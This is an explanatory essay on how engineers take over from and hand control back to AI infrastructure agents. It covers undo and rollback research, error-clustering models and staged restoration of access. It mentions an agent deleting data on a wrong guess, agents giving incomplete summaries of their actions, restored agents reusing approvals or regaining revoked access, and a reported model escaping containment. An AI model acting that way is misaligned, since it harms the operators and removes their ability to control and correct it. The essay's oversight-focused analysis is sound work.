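An honest agent can make mistakes like these because it writes its summary from the text in front of it, mostly the commands it sent and the replies it received. A reply can confirm a request without confirming its effect. The work of subagents may never reach the main agent, and in a long incident the early steps may no longer fit within the amount of text the model can handle. Somarouthu writes that long investigations reach this limit before any other. An agent may also fill a gap with a plausible guess, as the PocketOS agent did when it assumed its deletion would affect only staging.

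A provider's log comes from the system that received the requests, so it doesn't share these weaknesses. AWS records DevOps Agent's activity in CloudTrail, its general log of API calls, and in a journal that nobody can alter. The journal can still contain entries that were wrong when the agent wrote them. According to Microsoft, CloudTrail can also record what Azure SRE Agent does through AWS's tools, so a team can check Microsoft's agent against AWS's log.

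The engineer should search that log for every change since the incident began, whoever made it, and tick off the ones in the brief. Any that remain need an explanation. Searching only for the agent's main identity could miss changes made by a subagent or with a borrowed token. The log generally shows calls to the provider but not what a program did inside a database, so the engineer must also read the current settings from the live system. The brief is still useful because the log doesn't include the agent's reasons or plans.

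Palcuie lets Claude draft incident reports and summaries for the next shift. He considers the shift summaries perhaps the simplest benefit, and they work because his team records its actions in a shared channel as it goes. He warns against circulating incident reports that no person has checked, because future investigations will draw on them. His team tells Claude to leave a marked gap wherever it is unsure, and a report isn't official until someone has filled every gap. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, since doing so may reinforce a wrong answer.

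### Does delegation erode the skill a takeover needs?

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose the skills they no longer use, and many engineers expect AI agents to have the same effect. Palcuie adds that people woken by a fault are keen to remove its cause, and that an agent that quietly handles the alarm takes away that incentive. Budichenko states, in slides for a 2026 conference of reliability engineers, that senior engineers' skills have already declined and that people approve AI suggestions without checking them. The slide with these claims also gives statistics on the causes of AI-related security breaches and on how many firms are investing in training, but neither statistic measures skill.

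These are informed opinions, not based on any test of what engineers can do without an agent. The contrary evidence is equally weak. D'Antonio and Xie report that new team members learned procedures faster by watching the agent's suggestions, but they did not measure skill. The figures from Somarouthu and Malik cover the agents' performance rather than the engineers' skill.

A shorter average repair time can hide a loss of skill among engineers. Suppose engineers used to handle 100 incidents a month in an average of 60 minutes each. An agent now resolves 95 of them in ten minutes each, and the engineers take 120 minutes on each of the other five. The overall average falls to 15.5 minutes, although the engineers' own average has doubled. This increase doesn't prove that they have lost skill, because the agent leaves them the hardest incidents.

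To test whether engineers' skills fade when they delegate to an agent, researchers could give them similar practice incidents, without the agent, before delegation starts and again several months later. They would record how long the engineers took to find the cause and how many harmful changes they made, then compare the results with those of a team that still handled its own alarms. Without that comparison, I think the worry is plausible enough to justify regular practice, but these accounts don't support an estimate of how quickly skills fade.

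Teams could collect some evidence during ordinary work. When an incident is not urgent, the engineer can write down a diagnosis before reading the agent's, and the team can later compare both with the confirmed cause. This keeps the engineer in practice, and a drop in the engineer's accuracy over several months would be an early warning of fading skill.

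## Research systems that let an agent's infrastructure changes be undone

The handover brief for the failing invoice service lists a way to reverse each change, but the engineer still has to do this by hand. Several research systems record how to reverse changes as the agent makes them, so that software can carry out the reversals. Reversing an agent's action is common. In a 2026 business survey cited in *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 79% of respondents had done so.

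Agent software in everyday use offers little help with undoing changes. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed 38 harnesses and runtimes, the software that runs agents and connects them to tools. Nearly all offered human approval and an isolated environment for the agent to work in, but none offered a way to offset changes an agent had already made to outside systems.

### How STRATUS repairs a cluster

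*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs Kubernetes clusters without waiting for a person. A detection agent watches for failures, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, a mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses repairs that made things worse. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. An ordinary program decides which agent runs next and never lets the mitigation and undo agents make changes at the same time.

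STRATUS scores how badly the cluster is doing:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. The mitigation agent works in transactions of up to 20 commands, and the system keeps or reverses each transaction as a whole.

1. Record the current state and its severity.
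2. Run the commands one after another.
3. Measure the severity again.
4. Keep the changes if the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, restore the recorded state.

Chen, Pan and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. In their proof, a transaction that STRATUS keeps leaves the cluster no worse than before, and one that it reverses returns the cluster to exactly its starting state, so no series of transactions can leave the cluster worse than the original failure did. The paper illustrates the rule with invented severity scores.

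| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Kept at 9 |
| Install a new version | 15, 22, 11 | Kept at 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15, 24, 30 | Reversed to 15 |

The guarantee covers only the end of each transaction. The paper calls the scores in between "hidden" because the other agents never see them, but customers are still affected by the state of the service during that time. The version upgrade starts by reducing the service to zero copies. An engineer who stops the agent right after that command takes over a service that isn't running, which is worse than the fault the agent was repairing.

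### The stack of executed actions

STRATUS keeps its completed commands in a stack, a list whose newest entry always comes off first. Each entry holds the command, the resource it changed and the state to restore. In the paper's example, the mitigation agent changes a service called geo twice and then deletes a pod (a running copy of a program). The undo agent restores the pod, then reverses the second change to geo, then the first. For each step, it gives the recorded state to Kubernetes, which recreates it through reconciliation loops of the kind that defeated Reddit's engineers.

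The undo agent follows the stack mechanically, but Chen, Pan and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses what to reverse. The mechanical version seems better for a takeover, because an engineer can read the stack and know what will happen.

STRATUS depends on undo restoring the earlier state exactly, so it refuses actions that have no undo. For example, it blocks namespace deletions and moves files to backup storage instead of deleting them. Chen, Pan and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that perfect undo is not yet possible for data inside applications or interactions with outside systems. Restoring a restarted program's settings, for instance, does not refund a customer the program has already charged.

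The severity score has a similar gap. A repair that empties a database table without setting off an alert would pass the check, and STRATUS would keep it.

### How much undo helped in tests

Chen, Pan and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into emulated cloud systems. The table gives the share of problems solved with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Today's agents would presumably score much higher, so the table is useful mainly for comparing the designs.

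| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Best competing agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS without retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it, because a second attempt rarely succeeded in a system that the first had damaged. The retries took time, though, and STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for the best competitor.

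On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failing pods cleared the fault because the program that injected the faults didn't recognise the new pods. Chen, Pan and colleagues point out that a real misconfiguration would survive a restart. The evidence for undo therefore comes from six extra problems in one small benchmark. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, also found that support for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than production.

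A competing project, *AOI* (2026), criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. The criticism is fair for STRATUS's mitigation agent, which plans and carries out repairs. AOI gives execution to a separate component that can run only commands on an approved list.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Long before AI agents, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas for databases in *Sagas* (1987). A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each one a compensating action, a new action that offsets it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. This may not restore the original state. For instance, a refund offsets a payment, but both remain on the bank statement.

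Suppose an agent is moving the online shop's invoice service to a new queue, which holds invoices until the service emails them. An engineer interrupts the agent after the third of four steps.

| Step | Compensating action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the new queue | Delete the new queue | Done |
| 2. Switch the invoice service to the new queue | Switch it back to the old queue | Done |
| 3. Copy 300 waiting invoices to the new queue, from which the service emails them | None for the emails, though the shop can send corrections | Done |
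| 4. Delete the old queue | None without a backup | Not started |

The reversal begins with step three, but nobody can unsend the 300 emails. The old queue still contains the same 300 invoices, so the engineer must remove them before reversing step two. Otherwise, the service will start reading the old queue and email every customer again.

After switching the service back, the engineer moves any invoices that have arrived in the new queue since the switch to the old one, then deletes the new queue. Deleting it first would have destroyed those invoices and left the service without a working queue.

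Finishing a change may be better than reversing it. If the 300 emails were correct, the move is almost finished, and deleting the old queue can wait until someone has checked everything. A saga that reverses automatically would remove the option to finish. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when a step is irreversible, a system should let the user decide what to do next instead of rolling back.

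The same paper recommends passing on compensating actions along with permissions when one agent hands part of a job to another. Otherwise, the second agent may have the right to make a change but no instructions for offsetting it.

Somebody also has to write the compensating actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM, a system in which a language model writes them while planning the work. A model that overlooked the duplicate invoices in its plan would probably overlook them in the compensating actions too. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that writes a reversal script for every action it proposes and attaches it to the analyst's ticket, where the analyst can run it with one click. This would suit a takeover well, because a person can still reach the script after stopping the agent. But the script can be wrong if the system has changed since the agent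 wrote it.

### Reversibility classes

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent.

| Class | Definition | Infrastructure example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a log |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Changing a service's memory limit |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a later action can make the result acceptable | Emailing the wrong maintenance date |
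| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of a database |

The term "idempotent" is slightly confusing here. Engineers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, which would include setting the number of copies to 12. Zhai and colleagues use the word only for actions that don't change the outside world.

Zhai and colleagues also distinguish the agent's memory from the state of the world. Software can always restore the memory, which consists of the text the agent is working from and the beliefs it has formed, to an earlier point. The world can be restored only as far as the agent's past actions allow. They conclude that reversibility limits how well an agent can adapt to new instructions. A better model plans better, but it still can't undo actions such as sending an email.

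Their algorithm handles a user who changes the instructions partway through a task. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, returns the agent to the point just before it, and reverses or compensates for everything after that point. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

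The algorithm can also discard good work done after the conflict, such as a correct firewall repair made ten minutes after the agent mishandled a database. *REVISE* (2026) tracks which steps depend on one another, so it can keep later work that it can show is still valid.

An action's class can depend on circumstances. Deleting a Railway volume through the API was irreversible until the company added its 48-hour delay. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) treats an overly broad deletion as compensable if a snapshot exists. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi therefore use rules based on the details of each call as well as the tool's name. They rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. In their experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether anyone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since.

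The ratings are still uncertain. A reviewer with AI help approved ratings for 148 tools, but only 75 matched Waghmare and Sufi's own. A team should test that a tool's changes can be undone before relying on a rating that marks them as reversible.

Refusing everything irreversible can also make an agent perform worse. Before each call that would change something, Kang and colleagues' system looks for a way to undo it, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. In simulated customer service, this improved the average score in eight of 18 combinations of model and subject area. Stronger models often did worse with it, probably because some tasks require a step that can't be undone.

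### Holding effects back until a commit point

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for undo by delaying an agent's effects. When the agent edits or deletes files, Cordon applies the changes to a separate view, called shadow state, that only the agent can see. Messages, API calls and other external actions wait in an outbox. At the commit point, Cordon checks the task as a whole. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

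Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is routine, but the message may contain the key. Cordon tracks which sources each result came from, so it can stop the message before anyone receives it.

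Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An ordinary agent caused the harmful effect in all of them. Stand-ins for existing defences prevented it in 14 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The team built the tasks around the risks that Cordon checks for, so the results give little evidence of how it would handle other risks.

The rollback tests are more relevant to a takeover. Cordon typically reversed a failed step in about four milliseconds, and the task could continue afterwards in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences behind because it restores only the files Git tracks, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough cleanup still failed in three trials because it did not restore file permissions.

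Cordon protects only actions that pass through it. Delaying an action also delays what the agent can learn from it. While a restart waits in the outbox, the agent can't find out whether it will cure the errors, and while a request to create a server waits there, the agent can't configure that server. Cordon therefore suits changes that an agent can prepare completely in advance, whereas STRATUS suits repairs that require trial and error. A team could combine them by letting the agent change reversible settings immediately while holding back its emails and deletions.

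### What a person can still cancel

Neither team tested a human takeover, but their designs determine what an engineer would find.

| When the engineer interrupts | STRATUS | Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| Partway through the commands | Completed commands are live. The engineer can reverse those on the stack. | Files are unchanged and external actions are waiting. The engineer can discard everything. |
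| During the commit | All the commands are live. The engineer can still reverse them. | Some external actions may have gone out. The engineer can cancel the rest. |
| After the commit | All the changes are live, and the safety rule no longer calls for undo. | All the approved effects are live. Each external one needs its own compensating action. |

In the invoice example, Cordon would have held the copied invoices in its outbox, so no customer would have received an email. STRATUS should have refused to copy them, but it would have needed a rule that adding an invoice to this queue leads to an email. Without that rule, its undo agent could have restored the queues but failed to account for the emails.

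A STRATUS-style system also makes it harder to cut off access. The undo agent needs write access, so an engineer who revokes the whole system's credentials also disables the undo. The mitigation agent and the undo agent should have separate credentials, and the engineer should be able to run the stack without either agent.

If Cordon crashes while a command is running and finds evidence during recovery that the command was partly carried out, it flags the command for manual review because it can't determine how far the command got. It resends an external action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

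### When the agent forgets what it did

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are records of progress from which an agent can resume. Wu and colleagues examined 12 such systems. Some save the conversation and task progress, some project files, and some an entire virtual machine. None has a general way of keeping checkpoints consistent with the agent's effects on outside services.

Wu and colleagues give an example from cloud work in which an agent requests a new credential and crashes before recording it. After the rollback, the agent has no record of the request, so it requests a second credential and manages that one instead. The first stays active but untracked, much like the resources orphaned by a double interrupt in Terraform.

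*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that an agent's recorded claims about its environment can become outdated when someone restores the environment. For example, an agent might check a deployment file and note that it passed. If the system then crashes, and recovery rebuilds the file from its original template but restores the agent's note, the agent may deploy a file nobody has checked. An engineer who reverses an agent's changes should therefore tell the agent, or clear its memory, before using it again, even for read-only work.

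Repeated requests are hard to catch because a language model rarely writes a request the same way twice. Payment services often prevent duplicates by ignoring any request whose identifying number they have already seen. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restored agents to a checkpoint just before an action they had already completed. The agents generated new numbers, so the simulated services treated the repeats as new requests. All ten trials produced duplicates, while ten runs without a rollback produced none. In infrastructure, the duplicate could be a second server that appears in no inventory.

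Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. If a restored agent repeats a request, the log returns the original reply. If the request has really changed, someone has to explicitly start a new branch of the task. They had not built this when they published, but *Resume Means Resume* (2026) later implemented a repair based on the same idea.

An agent that is rolled back perfectly may still repeat its mistake if the engineer doesn't also correct its plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The runs came from question-answering and programming tasks, and the proportions may differ for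 infrastructure.

### When rollback restores old permissions

A rollback can also bring back permissions that someone has already used or withdrawn. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives the example of a school that approves the purchase of one laptop. If the agent buys it and then returns to a checkpoint from before the purchase, the approval looks unused, and the agent can buy another.

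Zheng and colleagues tested this with single-use approvals. When the service checked only that an approval was genuine, both of the restored agent's attempts to reuse one succeeded. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. They also cite a report that a single-use token reappeared in Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets, after someone restored a snapshot.

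A takeover can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer revokes an agent's access at 14:00, then at 15:00 restores the access-control database from a backup made at 13:00. The backup lists the agent as authorised, so the agent can write again. The engineer needs to keep the revocation somewhere the restore doesn't touch, or repeat it before reconnecting the database.

### When undo erases a person's repair

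STRATUS assumes that nobody else is changing the system. Its lock applies only to its own agents and does not stop an engineer from making changes at a terminal. In a hypothetical example, the undo restores a checkout service's entire recorded configuration.

| Time | Event | Copies | Memory per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The system records the configuration | 4 | 2 GB |
| 14:02 | The agent raises the memory limit | 4 | 4 GB |
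| 14:05 | The engineer adds copies to handle a sale | 12 | 4 GB |
| 14:08 | The undo restores the 14:00 configuration | 4 | 2 GB |

The undo correctly removes the agent's change but also erases the engineer's. A Cursor user reported a similar problem, in which undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. Zheng and colleagues include this report among the problems they collected from 12 agent frameworks.

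A safer undo would restore only the setting the agent changed, and only if it still has the value the agent gave it. Here, the memory limit would return to 2 GB and the 12 copies would stay. If the engineer had since raised the limit to 6 GB, the undo would leave it alone and report the conflict.

*Cassette-Editor* (2026) describes media-editing software that people and agents share. To revert an early step, its agent writes a new edit that removes the step and keeps the later work. If a person edits anything while the agent is paused, the agent can't continue that run, which would also be a good rule for infrastructure. Two of its other rules would be dangerous for infrastructure. The software refuses a person's edits while the agent is working, and it lets the agent undo a person's steps. During an outage, an engineer must be able to take write access from the agent at any time, and the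 agent must not be able to undo the engineer's changes.

Checking individual settings still misses dependencies between them. For example, the agent might have added two servers that now run the engineer's extra copies. Because the servers themselves haven't changed since the agent created them, the undo would find no conflict and delete both, shutting down the engineer's copies.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) proposes recording everything each agent reads as well as what it writes, so that software can detect when one agent's work depends on something another agent changes. In the paper's example, one coding agent deletes data that another agent's code still uses. Both agents finish successfully, and the conflict appears only when the final tests fail. The system would also need to record what engineers read and change, but their reasons for a change rarely appear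 in a log. It is therefore safer for an engineer to finish undoing the agent's changes before making new ones. An engineer who can't wait should turn off automatic undo and preview each later reversal as a new change.

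## Deciding when to take control and when to give it back

The longer an engineer waits before taking over, the more of the agent's work they may have to undo. But an engineer who steps in after every small mistake might as well do the whole job. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing as a trade-off.

Their model has two regimes. In the human-directed regime, a person chooses what to do and how much effort to spend checking the AI's work. The AI still makes suggestions and can introduce errors through them, so this is not quite a takeover. In the autonomous regime, the AI chooses what to do, with only a small automatic safeguard.

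The supervisor weighs the project's value against several costs. Human direction costs money, and careful checking costs more. Each switch between regimes adds a cost, which in operations work would include an engineer's time reading the agent's handover brief. The model also penalises instability, so a project whose quality varies widely scores worse than a steady one with the same average.

### Errors that lead to more errors

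Yan and colleagues argue that an agent's errors cluster. For example, an agent may misdiagnose a test failure and change the wrong file, and the confusing output then makes its next diagnosis worse. In one recorded session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing after inspecting code that contained it.

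The model describes this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest form:

error rate now = baseline + the sum, over all past errors, of jump × e^(−decay × hours since the error)

Suppose an agent has a baseline rate of 0.2 errors an hour. Each error raises the rate by 0.6, and this increase decays at a rate of 1 per hour, so it shrinks by 63% every hour. The agent makes one error at 9:00, another at 9:30 and no more after that.

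| Time | Calculation | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9:00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Just after the first error | 0.2 + 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Just before the second error | 0.2 + 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Just after the second error | 0.2 + 0.36 + 0.6 | 1.16 |
| 10:30 | 0.2 + 0.13 + 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 12:30 | 0.2 + 0.02 + 0.03 | 0.25 |

The chance of another error within the hour is 55% just after the second error, compared with 18% in a quiet period. Over the long run, this agent averages 0.5 errors an hour. A forecast that ignored the agent's recent errors would always use that rate, which is too high in a quiet period and much too low at 9:30.

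### Why one threshold is not enough

The simplest rule is to take over when the agent's error rate rises above a threshold and hand back control when it falls below the same threshold. A sensible threshold is the rate at which the errors a person would prevent cost as much as the person's time. If an hour of supervision costs $140, an average error costs $250 and supervision prevents 80% of errors, the threshold is 0.7 errors an hour (0.7 × $250 × 0.8 = $140).

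With that threshold, the engineer takes over at 9:00, hands back at 9:11, takes over again at 9:30 and hands back at 10:09. That makes four handoffs in 69 minutes, and the first takeover may end before the engineer has understood what the agent was doing.

Using two thresholds avoids this. If the engineer takes over above 1.0 and hands back only below 0.4, the same errors lead to a single takeover, from 9:30 to 11:04. The more disruptive a handoff is, the further apart the thresholds should be. Engineers don't need to calculate exponentials to apply the takeover rule. With these numbers and no earlier errors, a threshold of 1.0 means two errors within 66 minutes, which a team can write in its runbook.

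The handback threshold should apply to the error rate the agent would have without supervision. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, checking reduces how much past errors add to the current rate, so an engineer who checks at half the maximum effort halves that amount. At 10:30 the supervised rate would be 0.38, which looks low enough for a handback, but it would return to 0.55 as soon as the engineer stopped checking.

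These fixed thresholds simplify the paper's method, in which the supervisor sets how urgently to switch but the exact moment is random. At an urgency of four switches an hour, the average wait is 15 minutes, and there is a 37% chance of waiting longer than that. Yan and colleagues say the method is a way to allocate supervision over time, not an emergency stop. It could not have helped PocketOS, whose takeover window was at most nine seconds. An action that could destroy data needs its own trigger, even if the agent has made no errors all week.

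### How well past errors predict new ones

Yan and colleagues tested whether an agent's history helps predict its errors by comparing models that use the history with otherwise matching models that don't. Their first dataset consists of coding-agent sessions from five GitHub projects. They tested the models on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 errors. The second dataset has 9,017 scored decisions, including 270 failures, from a benchmark that gives agents tasks with competing goals and constraints.

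Each model's score is its log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave more probability to what happened. On the coding sessions, history improved the score for the timing of errors by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6) and the score for timing and type together by 15.3. On the second dataset, the gain was 4.2 per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0).

These gains are modest. Spread over the 52 errors, the timing gain means the model with history did about 1.2 times as well per error. That is a reason to watch an agent more closely after it makes a mistake, but it doesn't establish a jump as large as the one in the example. The error labels are also provisional, and the researchers tried other versions of the analysis before choosing this one. The intervals don't account for either source of uncertainty.

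Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult stretch of work can produce several independent errors in a row. The comparison models allow for differences such as the project and the age of the session, but they can't capture every hard patch within a session. The cause matters for a takeover because correcting a false belief that is spreading through the agent's work should help with everything that follows. If the task is too hard, though, the agent will probably struggle again when it gets the task back.

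Experiments on language models give some support to the causal explanation. Yan and colleagues cite work in which researchers inserted errors into a model's earlier steps, which lowered its accuracy on later steps. The effect appeared in models of different sizes, but not in the tested versions that reason before they answer. Many current agents reason first, so their errors may cluster less than this model assumes.

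### What the simulations found

Yan and colleagues tested when to switch control in a simulated project, with no real agents or engineers. They trained a program to choose the work, the amount of checking and the urgency of each switch, then ran each policy 4,096 times from each starting regime. The scores combine all the benefits and drawbacks, and closer to zero is better.

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
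|---|---|---|
| Learned switching, with error history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without the timing of past errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | Not applicable |
| Person in control throughout | Not applicable | −96.0 |

Switching control worked best when the program had data on when past errors occurred. Without that data, and with a person in control at the start, switching did worse than leaving the person in control throughout. So, at least in this simulation, handing control back at the wrong time can be worse than not handing it back at all.

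Higher penalties for switching made the program stay longer with whichever controller it started with, so human control became rarer in runs that began with the AI and more common in runs that began with a person. Two thresholds set far apart would have the same effect.

The results also depend heavily on numbers that an operations team would struggle to estimate. Runs that began with the AI in control spent 0.9% of the time under human control when past errors had half their standard effect, 46.4% at the standard effect, and 73.6% at one and a half times the standard. Raising the cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the human share of these runs from 76.0% to 13.7%.

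A team with a rough estimate of either number could therefore justify almost any level of supervision. It would do better to start with a simple rule, such as taking over after two errors within an hour, and adjust it after reviewing real takeovers. The reviews should count both the errors that the rule missed and the takeovers that proved unnecessary.

### Errors that nobody notices and errors that do not fade

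The model depends on the supervisor learning of each error promptly. Suppose the team in the example discovers the 9:30 error only at 11:00. Until then, the calculated rate never exceeds 0.8. When the team adds the missing error, the formula gives 0.42, because 90 minutes have passed. The calculated rate never crosses the takeover threshold of 1.0, although the agent made two errors in half an hour.

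Infrastructure agents often make errors that go unnoticed at first. Grigorev's agent replaced one state file with another without triggering an alarm. A dashboard that measures only whether the shop is running won't show that orders are missing from a half-moved database. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delayed detection lets errors build up before anyone takes over and may make continuous supervision more valuable, but they leave this for future work.

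The decay is also a poor fit for some infrastructure errors. A mistaken claim may matter less as an agent moves on to other work, but a wrong state file does not become less dangerous with time. The contribution from an error like that should start to shrink only after someone has repaired the damage. Otherwise an agent could regain access by waiting.

The model also assumes that recent errors and checking don't affect the size of errors. It would therefore rate an agent that made three harmless typing mistakes as riskier than one that deleted a database once. A team could give serious errors a larger jump, but it would still have to judge how serious each one was.

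### How long a person needs to get ready

Yan and colleagues also assume that the human controller is costly but reliable. Research on cars that drive themselves under limited conditions gives a reason to doubt that reliability. When such a car reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over within a certain time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need to take over, measured from the signal to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake.

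One earlier analysis in the review found that the average time ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another, with an overall mean of 2.72. A minority of drivers took much longer than average, so a car that allowed only the average time would not give them enough.

The situation can affect takeover time more than distraction does. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 seconds.

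None of these times applies to operations work. A driver can look up and see the road, but an engineer has to reconstruct what happened from logs. The engineer may issue the first deliberate command long before understanding the fault. AWS engineers needed 50 minutes to trace the October 2025 outage to DynamoDB's DNS records.

The uneven spread of times probably does carry over. Suppose a team's last ten night-time takeovers took 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 15 and 35 minutes from the page to the first informed command. The average is ten minutes, but a plan that allowed ten minutes would have failed twice. If the agent in the example keeps working after its second error, it has a 17% chance of making another error within ten minutes and a 42% chance within 35 minutes.

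Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. A team could similarly allow more time at night or when the on-call engineer is new to the service. Drill results may be misleading, since the review found that times from driving simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars.

More warning is not always better, because drivers who are asked to take over too early may treat the request as a false alarm. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.7 would page someone after every error, about 12 times a day on average, and engineers would soon stop taking the pages seriously.

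A self-driving car may slow down while the driver gets ready to take over. Similarly, an infrastructure agent could hold off on new changes as soon as it pages an engineer, while finishing any step that would be dangerous to abandon. This gives the engineer more time to respond. But it depends on controls outside the agent, because an agent that has lost track of what it is doing may also be wrong about which steps are safe to finish.

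Someone who is awake and has seen an alert may still be slow to decide what to do. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a person acknowledged an alert about an OpenAI research model within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and about two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, gives a halt time of 35 seconds. *Control Room*, OpenAI's description of the system that performs the halt, measures that time from the decision to stop or pause a job. A faster switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide, so the team should agree beforehand who may stop an agent and on what evidence.

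### Handing control back in stages

After a full takeover, a low error rate is weak evidence for handing control back to the agent, because the agent hasn't been making changes. It should stay without write access until the team has other evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run.

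First, the engineer should understand both the original fault and the agent's mistake. Suppose the engineer who took over the failing invoice service finds that a nightly sales report was using up the database's connections. That explains the outage, but not why the agent blamed a new release and planned to empty a queue of 18,000 messages without reading any. Perhaps its instructions wrongly describe the queue as a store of duplicates. If so, someone can correct the instructions and give the agent the same evidence again to see whether its plan changes. If nobody can explain the mistake, the agent can return to other work but should not regain permission to empty queues.

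Next, the engineer should reconcile the records with the live system. After the database restarts, its connection limit is 400, while the declared configuration may still specify 200. The subagent's change lets queries run for 30 seconds instead of five. The invoice service runs release 51, though Git may list release 52. An agent that resumes control now will find these three differences and may overwrite all the live values, including any the engineer wants to keep. The engineer has to decide which values are right, record them, and cancel any old pending approvals.

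The agent also needs a handover brief from the engineer, because its notes describe the system as it was at 2:34 a.m. The brief should cover what the engineer changed, which of the agent's conclusions were wrong, and what the agent must leave alone. Starting a new session is safer than resuming the old one, which may continue with the next step of the abandoned plan.

The agent should then get its access back gradually, much as AWS restored its DNS automation in one region before the others.

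| Stage | What the agent may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Investigate and propose changes, which a person carries out | Its proposals have been sound, including on the kind of problem it got wrong |
| Limited writes | Make reversible changes to one service, one at a time | Each change had the intended effect and matches the provider's log |
| Normal work | Use its earlier permissions, except any it proved not to need | Not applicable |

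The read-only stage comes closest to Yan and colleagues' human-directed regime, because it exposes the agent's errors without letting them reach the live system. However, estimating the agent's error rate takes many proposals. If an engineer checks 20 and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 60 sound proposals, the upper limit is about 5%. These figures hold only if the proposals are independent. If errors cluster, 60 proposals from one calm afternoon are weaker evidence than 60 spread over a month that included two incidents.

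Few teams will wait for hundreds of proposals, so limits on what the agent can change have to make up for the remaining doubt. For the invoice service, the agent might be allowed to restart one worker program at a time and raise the connection limit by up to 10%, with a person approving everything else. The provider should enforce these limits through the agent's permissions. The agent should also receive new credentials and, where the target supports fencing tokens, a higher token number than the engineer's, such as 9 if the engineer held 8.

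The takeover threshold should be lower during this period. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 1.0, a single error would return the agent in the worked example to read-only access. This makes false alarms more likely, but they are less disruptive while somebody is already watching.

At 5 a.m., an engineer who has been working since 2:34 has a strong motive to believe that the agent is ready to resume control. Unless the service needs the agent overnight, the team can leave it read-only until morning and let someone who has slept decide.
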